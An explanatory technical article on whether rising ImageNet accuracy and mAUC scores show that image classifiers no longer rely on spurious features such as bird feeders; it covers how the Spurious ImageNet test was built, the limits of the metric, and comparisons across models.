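# Do higher ImageNet accuracy and higher mAUC show that vision models no longer depend on spurious correlations?

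## Spurious features in image classifiers and the question about accuracy

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. It learns the classes from labelled examples, and it can also learn to associate a class with things that often appear next to the object. For example, people often photograph hummingbirds at feeders. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, checked the "hummingbird" training photographs in ImageNet, the field's standard image collection, and found a feeder in 15% of them and part of a feeder in another 15%. They then searched for photographs without hummingbirds that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird", and found dozens. These showed empty feeders, red flowers and even bees on a feeder, although ImageNet has a separate "bee" class.

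A feeder that a classifier treats as evidence of a hummingbird is a *spurious feature*. Newer classifiers seem to depend less on such features. They score higher on ImageNet and tend to score higher on mAUC, an average that Neuhaus and colleagues introduced to measure how well a model separates photographs of a class from photographs that show only the spurious feature. The question is whether these higher scores show that vision models no longer depend on spurious correlations. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the trend real progress, but they also found classes on which strong models did no better than chance.

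### ImageNet and how a classifier reaches an answer

ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Developers call this full dataset ImageNet-21k when they use it for training. Most published accuracy figures refer to a smaller set, ImageNet-1k, which covers 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and places. It has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Researchers usually score their models on the validation set because the test labels are not public, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024).

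A modern classifier works in two stages. A neural network first turns the image *x* into a long list of numbers, φ(*x*), which respond to visual patterns. In ResNet50, a common network, the list has 2,048 entries. The final layer then computes a score for every class *k*, called a logit, as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

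$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights and the layers before them to give the labelled class a high probability on the training images. This procedure does not distinguish patterns in the object from patterns in its surroundings. If training images with feeders are more likely to be labelled "hummingbird", a positive weight from feeder patterns to that class can reduce the training error.

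Suppose, for example, that a classifier with only two classes, "bee" and "hummingbird", is given a photograph of a bee on a feeder. The bee adds 3 to the logit for "bee", and the feeder adds 4 to the logit for "hummingbird". The classifier then gives "hummingbird" a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or about 0.73, even though there is no bird in the picture.

Developers first train many models on a larger collection, such as ImageNet-21k or hundreds of millions of web images (*pre-training*). They then fit a final layer for the 1,000 classes and continue training on ImageNet-1k (*fine-tuning*). The choice of collection matters for spurious features because a larger one may include a class for the spurious cue itself. For example, ImageNet-21k has a class for bird feeders, so training on it may help a model tell the feeder from the bird.

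### How accurate the best models are now

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model scores the labelled class highest. The best current result is about 91%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured 91.3% for EVA-02, the top ImageNet model on a widely used public leaderboard, after excluding 1,886 validation images in which their annotators found no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Scores on the full validation set are similar. Codesota's page of published results, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), lists 90.1% for EVA-02 and 91.0% for CoCa, its highest entry.

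Models trained only on ImageNet-1k score lower. The largest model in *ViT-5* (2026), trained from scratch on the dataset's 1,000 classes, reaches 86.0%. General-purpose chat models score even lower. GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% when Volkov and colleagues let it describe each image freely and then matched its answer to the nearest class name.

The last few points of accuracy are hard to interpret because many of the labels are wrong and a third of the images show objects from several classes. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 points but left EVA-02's almost unchanged, at 91.4%.

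Part of EVA-02's original score comes from matching wrong labels. Among the images that show at least one ImageNet object, 91.4% have a correct original label, and EVA-02 correctly names an object in about 97% of those. These images can therefore account for at most 88.5 points of its original score of 91.3%. The rest must come from images whose original label is wrong, so EVA-02 gives the same wrong label as the dataset on at least a third of them. Models can learn some of these errors. Kisel and colleagues found that tigers make up a significant part of the class "tiger cat", nominally a striped domestic cat, in both the training and validation images, so a model that learns this mistake gains accuracy.

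Label errors are also common among the images that models still misclassify. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the validation set and found that 61% of the images they all got wrong had a wrong label. A gain of half a point at the top of the leaderboard may therefore have little to do with how a model recognises objects, including whether it relies on spurious features such as feeders.

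### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features. A feature, such as a feeder, is *correlated* with a class if it frequently appears in images with the class object but also appears without it. A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when a classifier learns it as a feature of the class. A spurious feature is *harmful* when it is enough on its own to make the classifier choose that class for an image without the class object. An image that contains the feature but not the object is a *cue-only image*.

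The definition includes its last stage because context is often legitimate evidence. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin. In one, a festival background and stripes on the face suggest body paint, and in the other, a beach and a sun hat suggest sunscreen. People also have to use the background to tell the two apart, but they would not report sunscreen on seeing an empty beach.

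Harmful spurious features come in two forms. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier assigns a class to images that contain only the spurious feature, so it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". A *spurious shared feature* occurs with two classes but more often with one of them. Jets of water, for example, appear in photographs of both fountains and fireboats but are more frequent in the "fireboat" training images, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". The same feature can cause both kinds of error, as when a feeder also leads the classifier to choose "hummingbird" over "bee" in a picture where a bee is clearly visible.

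Other researchers use the word "spurious" differently. In statistics it describes a non-causal relationship, such as one that arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that rely on this causal definition. Authors more often object that a correlation is irrelevant to the task, that it fails on new data, that a person would not use it, or that it is socially or ethically harmful. One of these objections can apply without the others. For example, a feeder is not part of a hummingbird, but it remains a useful clue as long as new photographs come from the same sources as the old ones. Neuhaus and colleagues also use "harmful" in a narrower sense than social harm, to mean only that the cue can trigger the prediction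 by itself.

### Why ImageNet accuracy can miss a class extension

Most of the problem comes from how ImageNet was built. As Kisel and colleagues describe, its makers gathered web images for each class name and then paid workers to confirm that the named object was in the picture. The makers collected the validation images in much the same way, so they chose pictures because they show one of the 1,000 objects. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate vision models, adds that the collection over-represents iconic views of single objects, which a model can often classify from regularities of the dataset.

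Suppose a classifier labels every empty feeder "hummingbird". Its validation accuracy will hardly drop, because the validation set contains few or no images of empty feeders. If feeders are as common in the validation images as in the training images, seven or eight of the 50 hummingbird images contain one, and in those the feeder makes the correct label more likely. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that monitoring test performance cannot detect a class extension, and that people are likely to notice it only after deployment.

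Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of the validation images show no ImageNet object. These images are a poor substitute for a test with cue-only images, because each still has a class label. If an image labelled "puck" shows hockey players but no visible puck, a model that answers "puck" from the players alone is marked correct.

There is some direct evidence that reducing a model's reliance on spurious features can lower its accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues took a ResNet50 that had been made robust to small deliberate changes to its input, and removed the positive contribution of known spurious features from its logits. Accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They attribute several of the new errors to classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where the object is often outside the cropped image. On those images, the modified model scores lower because it relies less on spurious features.

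Shared features are easier to catch, because a fountain labelled "fireboat" counts as an error. But these errors barely change overall accuracy. A model that got all 50 fountain images wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points.

### The inference in four steps

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain that a benchmark score estimates a model's error on further images of the same kind if the test images are independent of the model, come from one fixed distribution and are numerous enough. Any broader claim needs extra assumptions. They recommend that researchers state these assumptions, check them against evidence and narrow the claim wherever the evidence is weak.

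Going from higher averages to freedom from spurious correlations is a broader claim of this sort. It rests on four assumptions, each of which could fail while the others hold:

1. **More accurate models have a higher mAUC.** This concerns a pattern across many models. It could be true as a trend while two models with the same accuracy differ a good deal in how far they depend on cues.
2. **A higher mean implies that every class improved.** mAUC averages over 100 classes, so large gains on some of them can offset a lack of progress, or a decline, on others.
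3. **A higher AUC implies fewer wrong decisions.** The AUC for "hummingbird" depends on whether real hummingbirds receive a higher "hummingbird" probability than cue-only images do. The classifier's decision depends on which class comes first within a single image. An empty feeder can score below every real hummingbird and still have "hummingbird" as its top class.
4. **The tested cues represent those that a classifier meets in use.** The test behind mAUC covers one cue for each of 100 classes, and the researchers found all of these cues by examining a single network. A deployed classifier will also meet cues that nobody has looked for.

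## How the Spurious ImageNet test was built and what mAUC measures

A test for harmful spurious features needs photographs that show a cue without the object, and the ImageNet validation set has few or none. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore built a separate test set, Spurious ImageNet. They first examined one network for cues it used as evidence for a class, then collected photographs from outside ImageNet of 100 of those cues. Their choices at both stages affect what the resulting score, mAUC, can show.

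### An adversarially robust network

The search began with a ResNet50 trained to withstand *adversarial* changes, which are small changes made to an image to alter a classifier's answer. In an ordinary network, faint noise can raise the probability of almost any class. To counter this, adversarial training changes the training images, within a fixed limit, in the way that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to classify them correctly.

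The researchers needed such a network to generate images of the patterns that raise a class score. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) had compared three versions of ResNet50 by altering pictures to make each network as confident as possible in a chosen class. The ordinary network became highly confident without any visible feature of that class appearing, while the two robust networks became confident only when the changes added recognisable features of the class. Neuhaus and colleagues used the robust network that produced the better images, which its developers had first trained against one type of change and then fine-tuned against several. Boreiko and colleagues had already used it to find one spurious feature, a watermark that counted as evidence for the apple class "Granny Smith" because of a bias in the training photographs.

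Making a network robust lowers its accuracy. The cues in Spurious ImageNet come from a robust network that gets more than two in five ordinary images wrong, and Boreiko and colleagues measured its accuracy at 44.6% when an adversary could alter each image up to a set limit. A more accurate model may not use the same cues, and may use others that this network never learned.

### Neural PCA: splitting a class score into parts

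To find out what a class score is made of, Neuhaus and colleagues take the numbers φ(*x*) that the final layer adds up for a class *k*, multiply each by its weight and keep the products separate:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In ResNet50 this gives 2,048 products, and their sum plus the constant *b<sub>k</sub>* is the logit.

Looking at the products one at a time would not work well, because 2,048 numbers have to serve 1,000 classes and many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers instead looked for combinations of products that rise and fall together. They used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of data varies most, and ran it separately on the training images of each class. For class *k* they subtract the class average ψ̄<sub>k</sub> from each image's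 products, compute the covariance matrix, and take its eigenvectors *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Each eigenvector is one *neural PCA component*. Its contribution to the logit is

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\,\big[\psi_{kj}(x) - \bar\psi_{kj}\big]\Big)$$

Here *j* runs over the 2,048 products. The second factor measures how far the image lies from the class average in direction *v<sub>l</sub>*. The first factor is the sum of the entries of *v<sub>l</sub>*, and it converts that distance into a change in the logit. Adding up all components gives the logit exactly:

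$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \sum_j \bar\psi_{kj} + b_k$$

The last two terms are the same for every image, so all differences between images come from the components.

Suppose a network had only two numbers, one for bird patterns and one for feeder patterns, and each formed its own component. In the average "hummingbird" training image, the bird product is 3 and the feeder product is 1. In a photograph of a feeder with no bird, they are 0 and 5. The bird component then contributes −3, the feeder component contributes +4, and the constant part is 4 + *b*. The logit is 5 + *b*, which is higher than the average hummingbird photograph's 4 + *b* because of the large positive feeder component.

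PCA works well for cues that appear in only some images of a class. Feeders are prominent in some hummingbird photographs and absent from most, so they produce variation. The second component for "hummingbird" captured them. A cue that looked the same in every training photograph would go into the class average and not show up as a component.

Salient ImageNet, an earlier search by Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi, ranked single neurons by their average contribution to a class. Neuhaus and colleagues applied both this method and their PCA method to the same network and found that the top neurons often duplicated one another. For "badger", three of the top five neurons had the same five highest-scoring training images. PCA components are at right angles to each other, which makes such repetition less likely, and in this comparison they covered a wider range of images. For "groom", three of the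 five components picked out a bride, a ceiling with lamps, and trees, respectively.

### Generating an image from grey

A component is only a list of numbers, so the researchers needed a way to see what it responds to. They used the training images with the highest values of α, and they also generated a new picture for each component. The starting point *g* is a uniform grey image. A search of 200 steps then looks for the change δ that raises the component most:

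$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \alpha_l^{(k)}(g+\delta)$$

The limit of 30 on the total size of the change prevents exaggerated patterns. The starting image is grey and contains neither a bird nor a feeder, so anything recognisable in the result comes from the network. Singla and Feizi had instead amplified patterns in training photographs, which already showed the feature.

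The search maximises one component, not the class probability, so the researchers could use that probability as a separate check. If the generated picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still labels it "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that label. If the confidence is low, the network may use the feature, but the feature is unlikely to be harmful in the sense defined earlier.

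For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues generated pictures for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten components whose pictures received the highest probability for the class, which reduced the amount of material to inspect.

### Labelling the components

A machine-learning researcher then went through the ten components of every class. For each one, the labeller saw the generated picture and the five training images with the highest α. Each image came with a heatmap from GradCAM, a method that marks the regions contributing most to a score. The labeller marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

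- the generated picture mainly showed something that does not belong to the class;
- the five training images consistently showed the same thing;
- the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas away from the class object.

The first reviewer took about 45 seconds per class on average, or about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked those components and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 features in 233 classes. Because the second person reviewed only the marked components, this step could not recover any that the first had missed.

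### Collecting the photographs

The researchers chose 100 of the 322 features, each from a different class, and looked for photographs of them in OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million images. They filtered the photographs with four classifiers: the robust ResNet50 and three ordinary networks, ResNeXt101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B. A photograph qualified for a class only if at least two of the four assigned it to that class. The researchers then sorted the qualifying photographs by α, with the strongest responses first.

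Two people then labeled each photograph "in" if it contained features of the class, "out" if it showed only the spurious feature, or "trash" if it showed neither the class nor anything close to the spurious feature. A photograph entered the test only if both people chose "out". Spurious ImageNet has 7,500 images, 75 for each of 100 classes.

The cue for a class can include more than one kind of object. The component for "hummingbird" responds to red flowers as well as feeders. Many of the highest-ranked OpenImages photographs showed flowers, partly because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders.

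### From pairs of images to a score

For each class, the test compares the 50 ImageNet validation images labelled with that class with the 75 cue-only images. The model gives every image a probability for that class. A model that does not depend on the cue should give higher probabilities to the validation images.

The *class-wise AUC* is the share of pairs in which this happens. Each pair has one validation image *x* and one cue-only image *z*, and a tie counts as half:

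$$\text{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{50 \cdot 75}\sum_{x}\sum_{z}\Big(\mathbb{1}[p_k(x) > p_k(z)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[p_k(x) = p_k(z)]\Big)$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of class images above a probability threshold against the share of cue-only images above it, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. *mAUC* is the mean over the 100 classes:

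$$\text{mAUC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} \text{AUC}_k$$

An AUC of 1 means that every validation image scores above every cue-only image, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The robust ResNet50 has an AUC of 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually gives a higher "flagpole" probability to a flag without a visible pole than to a validation photograph of a flagpole.

A low AUC means different things depending on how common the cue is in the class. A model that uses only the cue gives the same probability to every image with the cue and a lower one to every image without it. If a share *q* of the validation images contains the cue, those images tie with the cue-only images and the rest score lower, so the AUC is *q*/2. That is 0.075 for a cue found in 15% of the validation images and 0.5 for a cue found in all of them. Two classes can therefore have very different AUCs even though the model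 depends completely on the cue in both. If a class nearly always appears with its cue, a model would score about 0.5 even if it had not learned the object at all.

Each class-wise AUC is also computed from few images. If one validation image's score drops from above the scores of all the cue-only images to below them, that class's AUC falls by 1/50, or 0.02, while mAUC falls by only 0.0002. Small differences between models are therefore harder to interpret for a single class than for the mean.

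### Correct ranking and wrong answers

AUC depends only on how the images rank by predicted class probability, so it can be high while the model mislabels most cue-only images. Suppose a class has three validation images with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four cue-only images with probabilities of 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.10. The table shows, for each pair, whether the validation image scores higher.

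| Validation image | Cue-only 0.85 | Cue-only 0.70 | Cue-only 0.55 | Cue-only 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | no | no | yes | yes |

The model orders 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. But it gives three of the four cue-only images a probability above 0.5 for the class. No other class can have a higher probability, so the model mislabels all three.

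Suppose a new model raises the score of the weakest validation image from 0.60 to 0.88 and changes no other score. The AUC rises to 1 because every validation image now scores above every cue-only image. This gain comes entirely from greater confidence in a real object. The model still makes the same three mistakes because it responds to the cue as strongly as before.

A perfect AUC does mean that some threshold separates the two sets. In this example, a user who accepted the class only when it scored above 0.86 would avoid all three errors. But an ordinary classifier has no such threshold and reports whichever class scores highest. The user would also need cue-only images for every class to set the threshold. Neuhaus and colleagues warn about this limit and give the example of the class "quill", where a strong model has a high AUC but many wrong answers. The share of cue-only images that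 a model assigns to the class measures these errors directly, and mAUC does not include it.

### What the mean can hide

Averaging over classes removes more information. If 95 classes have an AUC of 0.94 and five have 0.50, the mAUC is

$$\frac{95 \times 0.94 + 5 \times 0.50}{100} = 0.918$$

A model with an AUC of 0.918 in every class would have the same mAUC as the first model, even though the first does no better than chance on five classes. The *worst-class AUC*, a model's lowest class-wise AUC, distinguishes the two because it is 0.50 for the first model and 0.918 for the second.

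A decline in a few classes over time can be just as hard to see without the class-wise values. If the 95 good classes each gain 0.01, the other five can each lose 0.19, from 0.50 to 0.31, and the mAUC stays the same. If those five lose only 0.10 each, the mAUC rises by 0.0045 and the model looks slightly better.

### The effect of filtering by four classifiers

Spurious ImageNet includes only photographs that at least two of the filter's four classifiers mislabeled. On average, those four must therefore mislabel at least half of the test images. Other models have no such minimum error rate, so a newer model can look better than these four partly because it makes different mistakes.

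ImageNet-A shows how large this effect can be. Its makers collected photographs from the web and kept those that one ResNet-50 got wrong. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Test sets made without such filtering showed smaller initial drops in accuracy and slower progress. Taori and colleagues concluded that filtering by a model's errors can produce a test that is hard only for an existing class of models.

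A small mAUC difference between two models could also depend on which classifiers served as the filter. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to remove easy examples from four datasets. The filtered sets were harder for nearly all models, and hardest for models built on the same pre-trained network as the filter. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. If image classifiers behave in the same way, models related to the four filter models, such as the larger ConvNeXt-L, may be at a disadvantage on Spurious ImageNet.

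Filtering in the language study also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed. This is less of a concern for Spurious ImageNet, because two people had to agree on every photograph. Requiring two votes out of four also makes the set less dependent on one network than ImageNet-A is, although the sorting by α used only the robust ResNet50.

There is some evidence that the cues cause errors even in images chosen without the filter. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, of buildings or canals without gondolas, and of US flags without flagpoles. They did not use model predictions or components to select them. The robust ResNet50 labelled six of the feeder images "hummingbird", eight of the building or canal images "gondola" and seven of the flag images "flagpole". However, the check covers only three classes, and the researchers had originally found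 the cues in this same network.

For these reasons, mAUC is better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often a cue causes errors in practice. The safest comparisons are between models that were neither used in the filter nor closely related to those that were.

### One cue for each of 100 classes

Spurious ImageNet covers fewer than a third of the spurious features its makers found. The other 222 have no test images, and 133 of the 233 affected classes are missing from the test. A model could stop using the tested cue for a class but keep using another. This could happen with "groom", where brides, lamps and trees each formed a component.

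The selection of the 100 features also favoured strong, widely shared cues. Each feature had to pass the labelling stage, and the researchers had to find 75 suitable photographs for it that at least two classifiers got wrong. A cue that is rare in OpenImages, or that only one of the four networks uses, would be hard to include. mAUC therefore probably understates how well a model does on an average ImageNet class. The test also leaves out cues specific to newer models.

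For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi reported 630 spurious features, nearly twice as many as the search behind Spurious ImageNet, in 357 classes. They used looser criteria and a majority vote among five labellers, and they did not require that a feature trigger the class by itself. Yet they reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". Both searches were careful and examined similar networks but gave quite different lists, so neither list is likely to be complete.

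### Weak recognition of the class

A class-wise AUC can be low for reasons unrelated to the cue. If a model scores 0.85 for some class, mAUC does not show whether the model recognises the object well but still responds strongly to the cue, or recognises the object so poorly that many validation images get low probabilities and would rank below other photographs, whatever those showed.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) reused 50 of the cues from Spurious ImageNet to test versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To control for how well a model recognises a class in general, they computed two scores for each type of failure. The "spurious AUC" compares class images with misleading ones, and the "valid AUC" compares the same class images with photographs from unrelated ImageNet classes. If the valid AUC is 0.99 and the spurious AUC is 0.85, the model has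 trouble specifically with the misleading images. If both are near 0.85, the model recognises the class poorly in general. Larger versions of CLIP improved on both measures, so better general recognition may explain part of the rise in spurious AUC. The same could be true of the rise in mAUC among ImageNet classifiers.

Wrong labels in the validation set can also lower the score. Neuhaus and colleagues expect a classifier that does not depend on the cue to reach an AUC of 1, but this assumes that every validation image shows the object. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, which would be six images in an average class. An ideal model would give the labelled class a low probability on those six images, as it would on the cue-only images. If it ranked the six randomly against the cue-only images, they would rank higher in only half of the comparisons, and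 the model's AUC would be 0.94. The error rate differs between classes, so 0.94 is not an upper limit for mAUC, but a shortfall of a few hundredths may come from wrong labels rather than spurious features. A model that has learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes could score higher than the ideal one.

Validation images labelled "puck" that show only hockey players cause a similar difficulty. No model can reliably rank them above cue-only photographs by detecting a puck, because neither kind of image contains one. A low AUC for this class therefore reflects the validation images as well as the model, although it still shows that the model's "puck" answers are unreliable.

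### Models with 21,000 classes

Some of the highest mAUC values belong to models that classify images into all the classes of ImageNet-21k. These scores are not strictly comparable with those of 1,000-class models, because softmax divides the probability among all of a model's classes, and a model with a separate class for the cue can give that class most of the probability.

Suppose an empty feeder produces a logit of 4 for "hummingbird", and all other classes together add e² to the softmax sum. The probability of "hummingbird" is then e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88. If the class list also includes "bird feeder", with a logit of 6, the probability of "hummingbird" drops to e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e⁶), or 0.12. The AUC will probably rise, even though the feeder adds exactly as much to the "hummingbird" logit as before.

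This is an improvement for anyone who uses the full list, because the model now gives the right answer. But a user who needs one of the original 1,000 classes would have to remove "bird feeder" from the options, and the probability of "hummingbird" would return to 0.88. A difference in mAUC between a 21,000-class model and a 1,000-class model therefore reflects both what each network learned and which answers it can give.

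The larger class list of ImageNet-21k can also lower the score. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) point out that its 21,841 classes overlap, while the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k were chosen to be mutually exclusive. Each image has one label, which may be general or specific, so one photograph of a cow can be labelled "cow" and another "animal". A model trained on such labels may divide its probability between the specific and general classes, which lowers the probability of the specific class even when the object is clearly visible. The overall effect of the extra classes on AUC will differ from class to class. ImageNet-21k also has no official validation set, so Neuhaus and colleagues report no accuracy for these models, which therefore cannot be placed on a plot of mAUC against ImageNet accuracy.

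## What changes across models as ImageNet accuracy rises

More accurate ImageNet models tend to depend less on spurious features on several measures. The main evidence comes from three comparisons of models released up to 2023, which covered mAUC, the kinds of error that remain, and accuracy on images with and without the usual cue. Together they are fairly strong evidence that progress on ImageNet has reduced this dependence. It is less clear how much of the reduction comes with accuracy itself and how much comes from the larger training datasets behind many accurate models.

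### mAUC and accuracy

Neuhaus and colleagues scored 77 models on Spurious ImageNet and reported ImageNet accuracy for 63 of them, all except the 14 with 21,000 classes. The table shows some of those 63.

ResNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. ViT, DeiT3, BEiT, VOLO and EVA are transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them. The letters S, B, L and H stand for sizes from small to huge.

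| Model | Training data before any fine-tuning | Top-1 accuracy | mAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| DeiT3-S | ImageNet-1k | 81.4% | 0.851 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| DeiT3-S | ImageNet-21k | 83.1% | 0.845 |
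| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiTV2-L | ImageNet-21k | 88.4% | 0.921 |
| EfficientNet-B5 Noisy Student | JFT-300M | 86.1% | 0.924 |
| EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student | JFT-300M | 88.4% | 0.914 |
| ConvNeXt-L CLIP | LAION-2B | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| EVA-G | Other large image collection | 89.8% | 0.919 |

mAUC generally rises with ImageNet accuracy. All eight models with an accuracy of at least 88% have an mAUC between 0.905 and 0.921. Excluding the two adversarially robust networks, the 12 models below 83% all score lower, between 0.748 and 0.881.

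The link is much weaker within a narrower range. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the trend but give no correlation coefficient, so the coefficients here were calculated for this reference from their table (1 means all points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship). The coefficient is 0.47 for the 23 models trained only on ImageNet-1k and not made adversarially robust. Among these models, accuracy accounts for about 22% of the variation in mAUC, and each extra point of accuracy goes with an average mAUC gain of less than 0.01. The coefficient is 0.67 for the 22 models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

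These coefficients depend heavily on a few models. Adding the two robust ResNet50s to the group of 23 would raise the coefficient from 0.47 to 0.89, because they score far below the others on both measures. The higher coefficient would mostly reflect the difference between adversarial and ordinary training. Dropping the two versions of VOLO from the original 23 would lower the coefficient to 0.37. If the ResNet50, DeiT3-S and ViT-B were dropped instead, it would rise to 0.76, since all three have an mAUC of about 0.85 at an accuracy of about 81%.

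In some pairs of models, contrary to the trend, the more accurate one has the lower mAUC. ResNet101 has about twice as many layers as ResNet50 and is 1.6 points more accurate, but its mAUC is 0.103 lower. No model in the table exceeds ResNet50's mAUC by that much. In Noisy Student training, a trained model labels a large collection of images and a new model learns from those labels. Of the four EfficientNets trained this way, B5 is the smallest and least accurate but has the highest mAUC, 0.924. It also has a higher mAUC than every other model with 1,000 output classes, including L2, which is 2.3 points more accurate. These differences are far too large to come from one or two unusual images.

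### Pre-training on ImageNet-21k

A better way to use the table is to compare two versions of the same network, one trained on ImageNet-1k alone and one pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The pre-trained version has a higher mAUC in nine of the ten pairs. For example, mAUC rises from 0.850 to 0.917 for ViT-B and from 0.803 to 0.910 for ConvNeXt-L. The exception is DeiT3-S, whose mAUC falls from 0.851 to 0.845 although its accuracy rises by 1.7 points.

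With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the ten networks gain an average of 2.1 points of accuracy and 0.055 in mAUC. Based on the trend among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, that accuracy gain would predict an mAUC gain of only about 0.016, so the larger dataset seems to help with spurious features more than the higher accuracy alone would suggest. Two models with nearly equal accuracy show a similar difference. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an accuracy of 84.2% and an mAUC of 0.905, while an EfficientNet-B6 trained only on ImageNet-1k has an accuracy of 84.1% and an mAUC of 0.830.

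Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags, eucalyptus and bird feeders. If they are right, pre-training on a collection without such labels should help less, even if the collection is far larger. The ConvNeXt results fit that prediction. ConvNeXt-L scores 0.910 after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, but only 0.858 or 0.879, depending on the image size, after CLIP training on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. The LAION versions are still slightly more accurate.

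Detailed labels explain the scores of other models less well. A ViT-L trained on LAION-2B scores 0.912, almost the same as the 0.914 of a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-21k. EfficientNet-B5 got its record score without any ImageNet-21k labels. Results with a billion Instagram images also differ greatly between two similar networks. ResNeXt50 scores 0.857 with them and 0.783 without, while ResNet50 scores 0.850 with them and 0.851 without. Detailed labels are probably one way to weaken a spurious cue, and there appear to be others.

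Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k then takes some of the benefit away. For 14 networks, Neuhaus and colleagues scored both the original 21,000-class model and the fine-tuned one, and mAUC fell in 12 cases, by between 0.013 and 0.047. BEiTV2-L, the best model in the whole comparison, went from 0.951 to 0.921. The exceptions are the two Swin transformers, which rose from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898. (The paper's text counts them among the models that lost, but its table shows a gain.)

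Part of the fall in mAUC may reflect the loss of answers such as "bird feeder". The network may also change, because fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k photographs again rewards the use of any cue that correlates with the label. The two effects can't be separated using the scores. Either way, fine-tuning, which produces the accuracy developers report, lowered mAUC in most cases. Neuhaus and colleagues consider it an open question how to keep the benefit of detailed labels through fine-tuning.

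### Size, image resolution and architecture

Making a network larger without changing its data or design did little to raise mAUC. ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L, both trained on ImageNet-1k, score 0.802 and 0.803. Across three EfficientNets trained with the same method, accuracy rose 0.8 points from the smallest to the largest, while mAUC went from 0.828 to 0.831 and then to 0.826. ConvNeXtV2's mAUC did not improve from B to L but rose by 0.022 from L to H. Size helped most clearly in DeiT3 after ImageNet-21k pre-training, where the large version scores 0.895 and the small one 0.845.

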